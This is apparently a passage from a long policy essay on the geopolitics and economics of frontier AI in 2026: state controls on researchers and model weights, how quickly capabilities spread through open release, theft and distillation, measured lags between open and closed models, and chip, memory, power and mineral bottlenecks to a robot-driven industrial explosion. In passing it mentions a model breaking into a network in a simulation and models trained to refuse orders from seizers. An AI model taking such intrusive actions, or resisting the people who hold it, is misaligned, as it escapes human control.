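Chinese officials have tried to keep AI companies and their staff from moving abroad. In April 2026 they blocked Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and reportedly stopped two of its co-founders from leaving the country, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites a Bloomberg report that top researchers at private companies have had to surrender their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, on the grounds that their work may expose them to state or commercial secrets. Such a rule makes sense if a developer's most valuable asset is what its staff know.

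Officials then turned to the models. In July they discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October they proposed export controls on 23 technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. Days later, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The account said, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps even if the controls covered the models, but that companies would face oversight if they transferred the technology or installed it on foreign servers.

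Chinese officials thus regulate the copying of weights more tightly than access to a running model, whereas the American order cut off access. The Chinese approach clearly gives a state more leverage, because the state can later switch off a service that runs on its own servers. The Straits Times commentary *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that officials are not stopping the outflow of weights now but are making clear that they could. They could stop only future releases, since foreigners already have the earlier weights.

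### When the state needs the company

The main reply is that a government may be able to close a developer but not to replace it. Officials already depend on the companies for information. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography in December, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Fable 5 dispute, the trusted partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its compute. Rozenshtein adds that strict controls on weights could bar some of the foreign researchers Anthropic would need to fix the problem that worried the government.

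The companies also help write the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticizes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. He considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Under the September accord, developers hire their own auditors.

So far, though, the American government has been able to play the companies off against one another. It has tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract with the Defense Department for classified work a day after Anthropic had tried to negotiate its terms. Anthropic has responded by suing, so it relies on one part of the state to protect it from another. A government can do this only while several companies offer models of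 similar quality. If one developer pulled far ahead, officials would have to accept its terms, do without the best model or take it by force.

Seizing model weights by force would work badly for a government now, because the model would soon fall behind and the researchers who could build the next one might leave. Transformative AI would change this. If the seized model could do the researchers' work, a government with enough chips would no longer need them. A developer might train its models to refuse orders from anyone who seized them, but a government with the weights and enough chips could try to train the refusal away.

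## How fast models and algorithms spread

A government that seizes a model, or a company that keeps one to itself, has a capability others lack only until someone else reaches the same level. Lately that has taken months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and by early November anyone could download a model that scored higher on a broad index of tests (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). But a rival with a finished model may still be unable to build the next one, so it matters what spreads as well as how fast.

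### Routes

| Route | What the receiver gets | What the receiver still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The finished model | The data and methods behind it, unless the developer publishes them too |
| Theft of weights | The finished model | The data, the methods and the owner's software for running it |
| Distillation | Some of a finished model's abilities | The methods that produced them |
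| Papers and moving staff | The methods | Chips, data and time to train |
| Independent rediscovery | The methods, and practice in finding more | Chips, data and time to train |

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, which means programming the parts of a website that visitors see. It was the first Chinese model to lead that table. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Storing them at one byte each takes 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100 chips. Most users therefore pay a company that has the chips. One such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues,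 2026) puts this at twice the volume of OpenAI's service for programmers at the end of March.

People who download weights can also adapt them. In June the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model that it had built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare, an American website about law and national security. Training a successor to Qwen would take far more work than adapting it.

Model weights can also spread without the owner's consent, through theft or leaks. In the best-known leak, Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. There is little public evidence of theft from the leading closed developers, either because theft is rare or because victims keep quiet. Copying a file the size of Kimi K3's over a one-gigabit connection would take a little over six hours, though an alert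 security team should notice so large a transfer. Chinese officials worry about their own companies' secrets too. They have discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offense under the National Security Law of 2015, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Distillation needs only access to a model's answers. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while evading detection. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) accepts that covert extraction happens on an industrial scale but thinks Washington exaggerates its importance. He writes that distillation helps Chinese developers get started on reasoning, but that they also do serious engineering research of their own.

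The dates support him. If Moonshot targeted Fable 5, it had about five weeks between that model's release and Kimi K3's, and Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 for at least part of that time. On Raschka's broader index, Kimi K3 only matched a level that closed models had reached in the spring, before Fable 5 existed. Whatever Moonshot took, it did not get all of Fable 5's ability. A developer that relies on distillation also needs a new teacher model for each generation.

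Methods spread through published papers. Google's researchers described the Transformer in a 2017 paper, and their competitors built on it. Published methods can now also pass directly into AI systems, as probably happened with the newer models in Epoch AI's test.

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers mostly leave out, such as which approaches failed. In 2023, researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral, which released a competitive small model within months.

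Finally, a rival can work out the method for itself. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek matched it 130 days later with R1. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, not to copying. DeepSeek did learn from OpenAI's release that such a model was possible, and any developer that sells a product reveals that it can be built.

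### Measuring the lag

Raschka measures an open model's lag at release by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. He uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because it puts models from different years on one scale, whereas the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version.

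| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was the best closed model, with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a score Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

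An open model's lag grows by a day every day after its release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's went from 64 days to 93 in a month. If Kimi K3 had been the best open model from mid-July until K3.1 Pro replaced it on November 4, the best open model's lag would have grown from 95 days to about 206 before dropping to 64. Someone who always used the best open model would have been about five months behind on average over that period.

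A lag measured in days also doesn't show how much progress was made in that time. The best closed score rose by roughly 14 points in the 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and by roughly 31 in the 93 days after that. A point may not represent the same amount of ability across the whole scale, but a three-month lag seems to have represented more progress in the autumn than in the summer.

Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that the world's best model dated from February and was still not available to the public. He also asked why Anthropic, in a period of fast progress, would not keep its best model six months ahead of what it sells. A six-month gap would lengthen the 93-day lag to about nine months.

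Benchmarks can also make an open model look more useful than it is. R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, yet Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think the models of summer 2026 are useful for such work. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion.

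Cloutier and colleagues use different tests for each of three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic. They change tests because a benchmark stops being informative once developers have trained toward it and nearly all models score well. In the early scaling era, for example, they compared Meta's Llama 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on school mathematics, trivia and short programming problems. They ran most of the tests themselves, on the hardware and software in use when each open model came out.

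In every era, a closed developer jumped ahead, others worked out how, and the gap closed. Open models matched each era's first closed model in half the time it had taken in the era before. Matching that first model is easier than matching the best closed model of the day, because the leader has usually improved by then. Three eras also give only two halvings, which is not much to extrapolate from, and Cloutier and colleagues concede that some of the tests have known faults.

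Other estimates of the lag are longer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, leading Chinese founders say that their shortage of compute leaves China about two years behind the United States. Founders who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but they also see what their companies cannot attempt, which benchmarks do not measure.

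### Little compute and a short lag

Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic will have 5 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2026, 25 to 50 times the 100 to 200 megawatts of a leading Chinese developer other than ByteDance, which has much more. If ability depended only on compute, a developer with so much less of it should not be only three months behind.

The compute gap was smaller while developers were building this year's models. Anthropic started 2026 with less than 2 gigawatts, at most 10 to 20 times what Patel estimates the Chinese developers have. His estimates may miss some of their compute, since an article in Just Security (2026) accuses them of smuggling American chips and using data centers abroad to get around export controls. Even so, a tenfold advantage in compute that gives a lead of only a few months needs explaining.

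Imitating a leading model may take few resources. A follower could skip many of the leader's experiments, because the leader's products show which research directions work. It could also manage the final training run, since pretraining Mythos took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, according to Patel.

Copying alone, though, can hardly explain the 64-day lag between the release of Fable 5.1 on September 1 and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. If Moonshot had started a pretraining run of that length only after seeing Fable 5.1, it would have had almost no time left for the later stages of training. It must have already been working on the improvement, already had a good base model to improve, or both.

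The other possibility is that compute matters less than its owners claim, and that good researchers can do with 200 megawatts most of what others do with gigawatts. Fedasiuk's examples fit this, including the change behind R1 and Moonshot's work on "agent swarming", in which many copies of a model divide up a task. So does Amazon's position, since it is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, yet its model Ergo came out with a lag nearly three times as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's. However, Amazon may have given Ergo only a small part of that compute, so the comparison shows that owning chips is not enough, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

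If Chinese developers mainly imitate, they should stay close behind the leaders, seldom pass them, and slow down when there is less to copy. If they instead need less compute, they should sometimes lead. Kimi K3's first place on a single coding leaderboard supports the second explanation, but every open model in Raschka's list trailed on the broad index. The evidence favors imitation, helped by research good enough to make use of what leaks. If so, the leaders' large research budgets still matter, because followers learn from the leaders' experiments which approaches to pursue.

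### Converting a lead into chips

To compare a lead in models with a lead in hardware, both need the same unit. If the compute required for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, then

compute worth of a lead = g^(days of lead ÷ 365)

and a hardware advantage of R-fold is worth ln R ÷ ln g years of progress. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a 93-day lead is worth about 1.6 times the compute.

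| Yearly fall in compute needed | 93-day lead is worth | 177-day lead is worth | 50-fold compute is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 times the compute | 1.7 times | 3.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 2.2 years |
| 50-fold | 2.7 times | 6.7 times | 1 year |
| 216-fold | 3.9 times | 14 times | 9 months |

The 3-fold row uses Dwarkesh Patel's assumption about the compute needed to run a model, and the 50-fold row uses the top of Ho and colleagues' range. The last row assumes that three years of sixfold progress happen in one year, which Forethought's researchers thought more likely than not if AI took over AI software research.

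A lead of a given length is worth more when algorithms improve faster. For a 93-day lead to make up for a 50-fold gap in hardware, the compute needed for a given capability would have to fall more than four million-fold in a year, which is about eight and a half years of progress at the present rate. Forethought's researchers did not rule out an explosion that large, but no rate of progress measured so far comes near it.

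The weakest step in the conversion is treating a lag in ability as a lag in algorithms. Ability also grows with compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it rose by 0.55 a year, of which algorithms contributed only 0.297. A follower 93 days behind in ability is therefore short by 0.55 × 93/365, or 0.14. If it trained its model with as much compute as the leader, its algorithms must account for the whole shortfall, and at 0.297 a year they are about 172 days behind. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the leader's advantage is then equivalent to 2.3 times the compute, compared with 1.6 times in the simple version.

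If the follower trained with a fiftieth of the leader's compute, the same formula would put its algorithms about 1.7 years ahead of the leader's. That is hard to believe of a company that trails on the broad index. More likely, the companies' final training runs are much closer in size than their total compute, which agrees with what Patel says about Mythos.

The sixfold rate is a rough estimate, and it averages over models of many sizes. Some algorithms, like the Transformer, help more at large scale, so a follower with few chips may gain less from the same discovery than the leader.

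For some purposes the conversion does not matter. Extra compute matters a lot in a market, where a developer wants to serve as many customers as it can. Breaking into a network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in a simulation, depends more on skill than on compute. Against an unprepared target, the lead of four to seven months that the AI Security Institute measured would matter more than any multiple of compute, because the follower cannot carry out the attack until it catches up.

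### Attempts to close the routes

How long the lag stays short depends partly on what governments and developers allow. American officials have targeted distillation first. On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding the watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation could not work, because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would instead punish the fraud Chinese companies use to get access, and he expects that stopping it would slow Chinese progress but not end it. According to another Lawfare article, American enforcement probably cannot change the incentives created by China's own rules, since developers there have to register their generative AI with the state to survive.

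The United States has less control over open weights. Khawam stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Cheung and Wang add that American law has no tools for regulating published weights, a gap that benefits Chinese developers.

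Restricting closed models may help open ones. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first American export control on a leading model rather than on chips, according to NCUSCR's *Open or Closed*. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a license that lets any company run it on its own hardware, and advertised it as free of borders. RANE rates GLM-5.2 almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. The department later lifted its order, but customers had seen that an American model could suddenly become unavailable.

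American companies have defended open release in the United States. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated July 24, points out that open-source software underlies most of the internet and some systems the American military uses. Hedlin wants the government to support safer American open-weight models, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese and users can often strip out their safeguards.

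China has both the leading open models and the stronger means of stopping their spread. The day after Kimi K3 came out, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai urging his audience to encourage open source and calling for monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure. According to The Wire China, officials had discussed limits on overseas access with companies, up to a bar on public release. Cheung and Wang expect officials to settle on a tiered system in which developers may release basic models freely, but must put advanced ones through a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country.

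The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed on October 16 are milder than that. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. One stated aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Exporters had to register certain transfers starting October 16, although the public could comment on the draft until November 15.

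*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. Releases since then do not yet show such a turn. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to continue releasing models openly, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

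Developers of closed models are holding back more than developers of open ones. Dylan Patel thinks the safety rules that OpenAI and Anthropic support slow those companies more than they slow the Chinese open-weight developers. If the imitation explanation is right, keeping models private should lengthen the lag.

A Chinese ban on releasing the strongest models would lengthen the lag for everyone who depends on downloadable models. Under such a ban, the best available open-weight model would probably have been Amazon Ergo, based on December 3 scores, and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93.

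## How fast physical inputs can be expanded or replaced

Someone without the best AI model can usually download an equally good one within months, but getting more chips may mean waiting for a new factory. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel said that a chip factory takes two to three years to build. A data center takes less than one, and Amazon has built them in as little as eight months. Shortages of power and buildings had held AI companies back in earlier years, but he expected chip production to be the main limit by the end of the decade.

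### Lithography machines and their mirrors

To make a chip, a fab coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer of the circuit onto it. The wafers for Nvidia's newest chips need about 70 such layers, about 20 of which require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, which sell for $300 million to $400 million each.

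Patel calculated that three and a half EUV machines, costing about $1.2 billion in total, can do the exposures for a gigawatt's worth of data center chips every year. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers, which need 1.1 million EUV exposures. Memory and the other chips bring the total to about 2 million exposures. Each machine exposes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which makes about 590,000 exposures a year.

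ASML makes about 70 machines a year. Patel expected it to make 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 in 2030, and he repeated the 2030 figure on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August. With the 250 to 300 machines they already have, chipmakers would have about 700 by the end of the decade. The world is adding about 30 gigawatts of AI chips in 2026, and Patel expects it to add 90 to 100 in 2029. If the 700 machines made no chips for phones or ordinary computers, they could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, which would allow AI production to double once more after 2029.

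This ceiling could rise, because Patel left out improvements in the machines. ASML plans to raise the power of the light source from 500 watts to 1,000. If each machine exposed twice as many wafers, the same 700 machines could supply 400 gigawatts a year.

Making many more machines is harder, mainly because of the mirrors. EUV light does not pass through glass lenses, so each machine focuses it with about 18 mirrors, which the German company Carl Zeiss makes from many extremely thin layers. A tiny flaw in a layer or in the curvature ruins the mirror. Seventy machines a year need only about 1,260 mirrors, so Zeiss works more like a craft workshop than a mass producer, and Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people there do this work. ASML then assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it together again, which takes many months.

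Establishing a second supplier of EUV machines would take even longer. Patel thinks China will have working machines by 2030 but will not yet be mass-producing them. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working laboratory machine to mass production.

Dwarkesh Patel suggested that chipmakers could also fall back on older fabs, which do not need EUV, since a chip made that way might do a third as much arithmetic as a newer one. Dylan Patel thought the loss would be much greater, because large models run on many chips at once and much of the delay comes from moving data between them. On two Chinese models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips did about 20 times as much work as the previous generation, even though both use the same class of manufacturing process. He doubted that designers could bring all these gains to older fabs. But the comparison also shows that better designs can get far more work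 out of the same wafers, so a limit measured in gigawatts is less strict than it looks.

### Fabs and memory

On the August podcast, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that expanding a fab costs $6 billion for each gigawatt of chips added to annual production. He had an AI model run SemiAnalysis's figures, which gave $3 billion to $4 billion for equipment, and he rounded the total up to cover the building and its clean rooms. The estimate is rough, though Dylan Patel did not dispute it. At that price, raising production from 30 gigawatts a year to 100 would cost about $420 billion, roughly twice what Dylan Patel expected the world to spend on chipmaking equipment in 2027.

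The return on such an investment looks enormous. After five years, a fab that makes a gigawatt of chips every year has provided 15 gigawatt-years of computing, because the first gigawatt has run for five years, the second for four, and so on. If each gigawatt-year earns $50 billion, the best rate Anthropic had reached, chips from the $6 billion fab have brought in $750 billion of AI revenue. Most of that has to pay for data centers, electricity and research, but even a small fraction would repay the fab many times over.

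The memory shortage has spread further beyond AI than any other. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, a computer's working memory, nearly three times as many wafers as the processors need. Memory makers can use the same factories to supply phones, laptops or AI, and AI companies pay more. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports a December forecast by the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that stores files. IDC expects the average phone to cost 28.7 percent more in 2026 and another 16.5 percent more in 2027. The number of phones priced below $200 is expected to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

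Forecasters have kept underestimating how long this will last. In February IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to fall 12.9 percent in 2026 and then grow slightly in 2027. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) ruled out a recovery before 2028, and by December the firm expected another fall of 12.6 percent in 2027. It now expects relief only in the second half of 2028, because new memory capacity will go to AI and servers first.

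### Why high prices have not brought more supply

Chip shortages persist partly because a fab ordered during a shortage opens two or three years later. But AI companies have been short of chips for years, so this delay cannot be the only reason.

One problem is that the suppliers that take longest to expand have not raised their prices to match demand. Memory makers have raised prices quickly, but ASML, according to Dylan Patel, has never raised a machine's price by more than the machine improved. He thinks anyone who could persuade ASML to sell a machine for $400 million should resell it for over $1 billion. By not charging more, ASML and Zeiss give up both a reason to expand and the money to do it.

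Chip suppliers also build somewhat less than their customers ask for, because many past booms in the industry ended in empty factories. The shortfall grows at each tier of the supply chain. If AI developers want 100 units and each of three tiers of suppliers builds 80 percent of what the tier above requests, the last tier prepares for 51. Suppliers do raise their expectations, but slowly. In March Zeiss saw no need to make mirrors for 100 machines a year, and by August it did. Patel thought that giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would change the outlook, although someone would have to do the same for every other company in the chain.

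He did not expect that to happen within the next three years, because capital is also short. He estimated that AI investment from 2024 to 2029 would total about $11 trillion. Companies could fund about $6 trillion of that from their own cash and would have to borrow the rest. Meta has recently borrowed at 5 to 6 percent, and he thought it would be willing to pay 8 percent. Borrowing on this scale raises interest rates for everyone, including the suppliers that need to build.

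Some suppliers also profit from the shortage. Amir (2026), in *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*, reports that Samsung's profits are still rising. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and each would earn less per memory chip if all three expanded quickly. But a firm that stays small while its rivals grow loses customers, so the incentive to hold back probably delays new factories more than it prevents them.

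### Power, sites and permits

Power plants use simpler technology than fabs, and a developer who cannot get a grid connection can install gas turbines next to the data center. But turbines have also run short, and Dylan Patel says people have bought them just to resell them. To add 150 gigawatts of data centers worldwide next year, builders would have to put up most of the buildings this year and have ordered the power plants before that. Akimitsu reported that new American power plants wait five years for a grid connection, which is longer than it takes to build a fab.

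Land itself is hardly a constraint, even for solar power, which uses far more of it than gas. Solar farms in the United States generally take between five and ten acres per megawatt of peak capacity. Because of nights and clouds, they produce on average about a quarter of their peak. A steady 100 gigawatts, around a fifth of what Americans now use, would therefore need about 400 gigawatts of panels. At ten acres per megawatt, the high end of the range,

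400,000 megawatts × 10 acres = 4 million acres

This is less than 0.2 percent of the country's roughly 2.3 billion acres, an area smaller than New Jersey. Battery losses would somewhat increase the area needed. At the $920 an acre that Trammell gives for Montana pasture, the land would cost about $3.7 billion. The data centers it powered would cost about $5 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt, more than a thousand times as much. Sunnier or better-placed land costs more, but even at ten times the price it would be less than 1 percent of the project's cost.

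A developer can buy 4 million acres much faster than it can get permission to use them. Dylan Patel mentioned in August that New York was banning data centers, that Texas was holding moratoriums, and that Ohio was trying to make builders pay the property taxes of everyone within a certain radius. He was listing complaints and gave no details, so the reach of these measures is unclear, but he expected them to reduce supply and raise costs. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if one state keeps the industry out, the industry will move to a neighboring state, which will collect the profits. That is plausible over a decade, but a company that has to move loses its place in the queue for a grid connection, so a few local refusals can matter a great deal over two or three years.

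### Minerals and Hotelling's rule

Ore deposits look like the best candidates for permanent scarcity, because each tonne mined is gone from the ground. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out how this should affect prices. Suppose copper sells for $10,000 a tonne and costs $6,000 to mine. An owner who sells a tonne today has $4,000 left, which grows to $4,200 in a year at 5 percent interest. She will wait to mine it only if she expects a margin at least that high next year. If owners expect a lower margin, they sell now and push today's price down, and if they expect a higher one, they hold back and push it up. The margin over mining cost should therefore rise at the rate of interest, doubling about every 14 years in this example. The price rises by only 2 percent in the first year, then faster as the margin makes up more of it.

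After inflation, the prices of most metals swung widely over the twentieth century instead of climbing steadily as Hotelling's rule predicts. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper, after inflation, in ten years, and all five were. Simon was partly lucky, since Ehrlich would have won in many other decades, but if prices had followed the rule, Ehrlich would have won in any decade.

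The rule assumes that owners know how much there is, and that mining costs and customers' needs stay the same. These assumptions are far from true for copper. The average ore mined has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 percent, but the world now produces 23 million tonnes a year because companies learned to process poorer rock in huge quantities. Reserves, the deposits worth mining at present prices, hold about 980 million tonnes. Geologists estimate a total of 5 billion to 6 billion tonnes, including undiscovered deposits, and a higher price turns more of this copper into reserves.

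*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical version of Binder's argument, estimates what happens if the economy grows many times larger. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would require mining roughly as much copper as has been mined in all of history. Mining costs rise as ore gets poorer, because miners must process twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper when the grade halves.

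| Size of economy | Copper mined to date | Grade of the next ore | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.6 billion | 0.37% | about 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4 billion | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | over 5 billion | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful because ten times today's copper would be 8 billion tonnes, more than geologists think is there. Below a grade of about 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals instead of separate grains, and extracting them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy of that size would have to use another material for much of its wiring.

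An economy short of copper could use aluminum, which makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. An aluminum wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors wound with aluminum are about 1.3 times as large. Copper owners therefore can't charge much more than the price at which buyers would switch. Iron is plentiful at any likely scale, and nickel could come from the seabed. Binder finds that even doubling or tripling the cost of metals would barely slow growth, because mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output.

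People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Electricity can replace oil in most uses, though he finds that growth would be slower without fossil fuels.

Under Hotelling's argument, very fast growth would also lead owners to sell minerals sooner. If interest rates rose to 50 percent, an owner would leave ore in the ground only if she expected her margin to grow by half every year. Most owners would rather sell at once and buy robots, so minerals would be cheap early on and expensive later. Most of China's hold over rare earths comes from a separate source, its control of refining.

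### Robots that build robots

These waiting times all depend on how quickly people now build things. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought described an "industrial explosion", in which robots make more robots and the factories that produce them. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of how fast this could happen, and his figures agree with theirs.

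The simplest version of Binder's calculation has one kind of machine. Suppose an economy has $100 of machines and buildings. In a year they make $100 worth of new ones, beyond the materials they use up, and $20 worth wears out. If nobody consumes anything, the stock grows at 80 percent a year. Today there would be no workers to run the extra machines, but if robots did that work, the growth could continue. Binder did the same calculation for about 400 American industries, using government tables from 2017 that record what each industry buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He assumed full automation but no other new technology.

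| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, no delays | 0.79 | about 10 months |
| Plus costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Plus people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These rates are based on factories running as hard as they would in a national emergency. The robots add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* models a robot economy that can use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and more labor-intensive methods, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months.

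The economy could not grow at this rate immediately because, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains, the United States makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. In Binder's model, total output takes several years to double after the arrival of AI that can do all human work. Electricity takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Robots also start from a low base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. If that continued, annual production would pass 10 million in 2030. This projection assumes that people still run the factories, so it excludes any work robots might do there.

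Chips are the most serious bottleneck in the argument. Binder assumes that a server with eight GPUs can replace about 130 workers, or about 16 per GPU. That is close to the middle of Epoch AI's range for today's models but far above Dwarkesh Patel's guess of about one worker per GPU. Replacing the roughly 160 million Americans who have jobs would take about 10 gigawatts of chips at Binder's figure, a third of what the world is adding this year. At Patel's, it would take about 170 gigawatts, nearly all that 700 EUV machines could make in a year. Binder also tested a case in which robots and compute cost ten times as much, and output still doubled in just over two years at today's factory hours. But Patel's guess implies about 16 times as many GPUs per worker, more than that case covers.

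A reader of the first part objected that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the physical capital and that starting more factories can make up for long construction times, but he added that he had not studied the question in detail. His answer is right in principle, but it requires a lot of construction at once. If a fab takes three years to build, doubling chip capacity every year requires fabs under construction with seven times the existing capacity. If a fab took six months, the figure would be about 40 percent. The first doublings are also out of reach, because nobody has ordered the fabs they would need.

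Robot crews working day and night could shorten construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks three to six months is plausible for most buildings. It is less clear that more labor would help Zeiss, which is short of people with rare skills. If AI could learn to make the mirrors as well as Zeiss's few hundred specialists, thousands of copies could do the work, and production would take only as long as the polishing, coating and testing. If some part of the process could not be automated, it would hold up the rest.

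The economists Jones and Tonetti model automation with the same kind of production function as the earlier land example, so lagging tasks can hold back output just as scarce land did. Binder accepts that some tasks may stay with people, but he thinks they would cause only a limited delay. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could move into it from the other 19, and production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This works for tasks that most people can learn, but most people can't learn to make EUV mirrors.

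Even the slower growth scenarios would matter for power. If economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, and Binder expects that output to include weapons.

### Shortages that end and shortages that do not

Memory should stay scarce until at least 2028, and EUV machines into the 2030s unless they improve faster than Dylan Patel assumed. Grid connections take about five years at the current pace. These shortages last far longer than the lag between competing AI models, so a company or country that has already secured chips and power has an advantage that rivals cannot copy in a few months. But investment can end all these shortages, and AI might learn the scarcest part, which is the skill to make EUV mirrors.

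Permits stay scarce only as long as governments want them to. Copper ore will run down, but buyers can switch to aluminum. Oil will run out in any economy that grows several times larger while still relying on it. The remaining input is land, along with the sunlight that falls on it. The solar farms in the example would have to grow 100-fold, to about 400 million acres, to cover as much of the United States as cropland does now. Even a robot economy that doubled every year would need almost seven years to do that. Until then, a solar developer turned down by one landowner would have plenty of others to buy from.

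## Who has earned the money so far

Buyers lose money while they wait for memory, chips or a grid connection, so whoever already has these can charge more. The AI industry had several such shortages between 2023 and 2026, and company accounts show who profited from them.

### Why profit gathers at the scarcest stage

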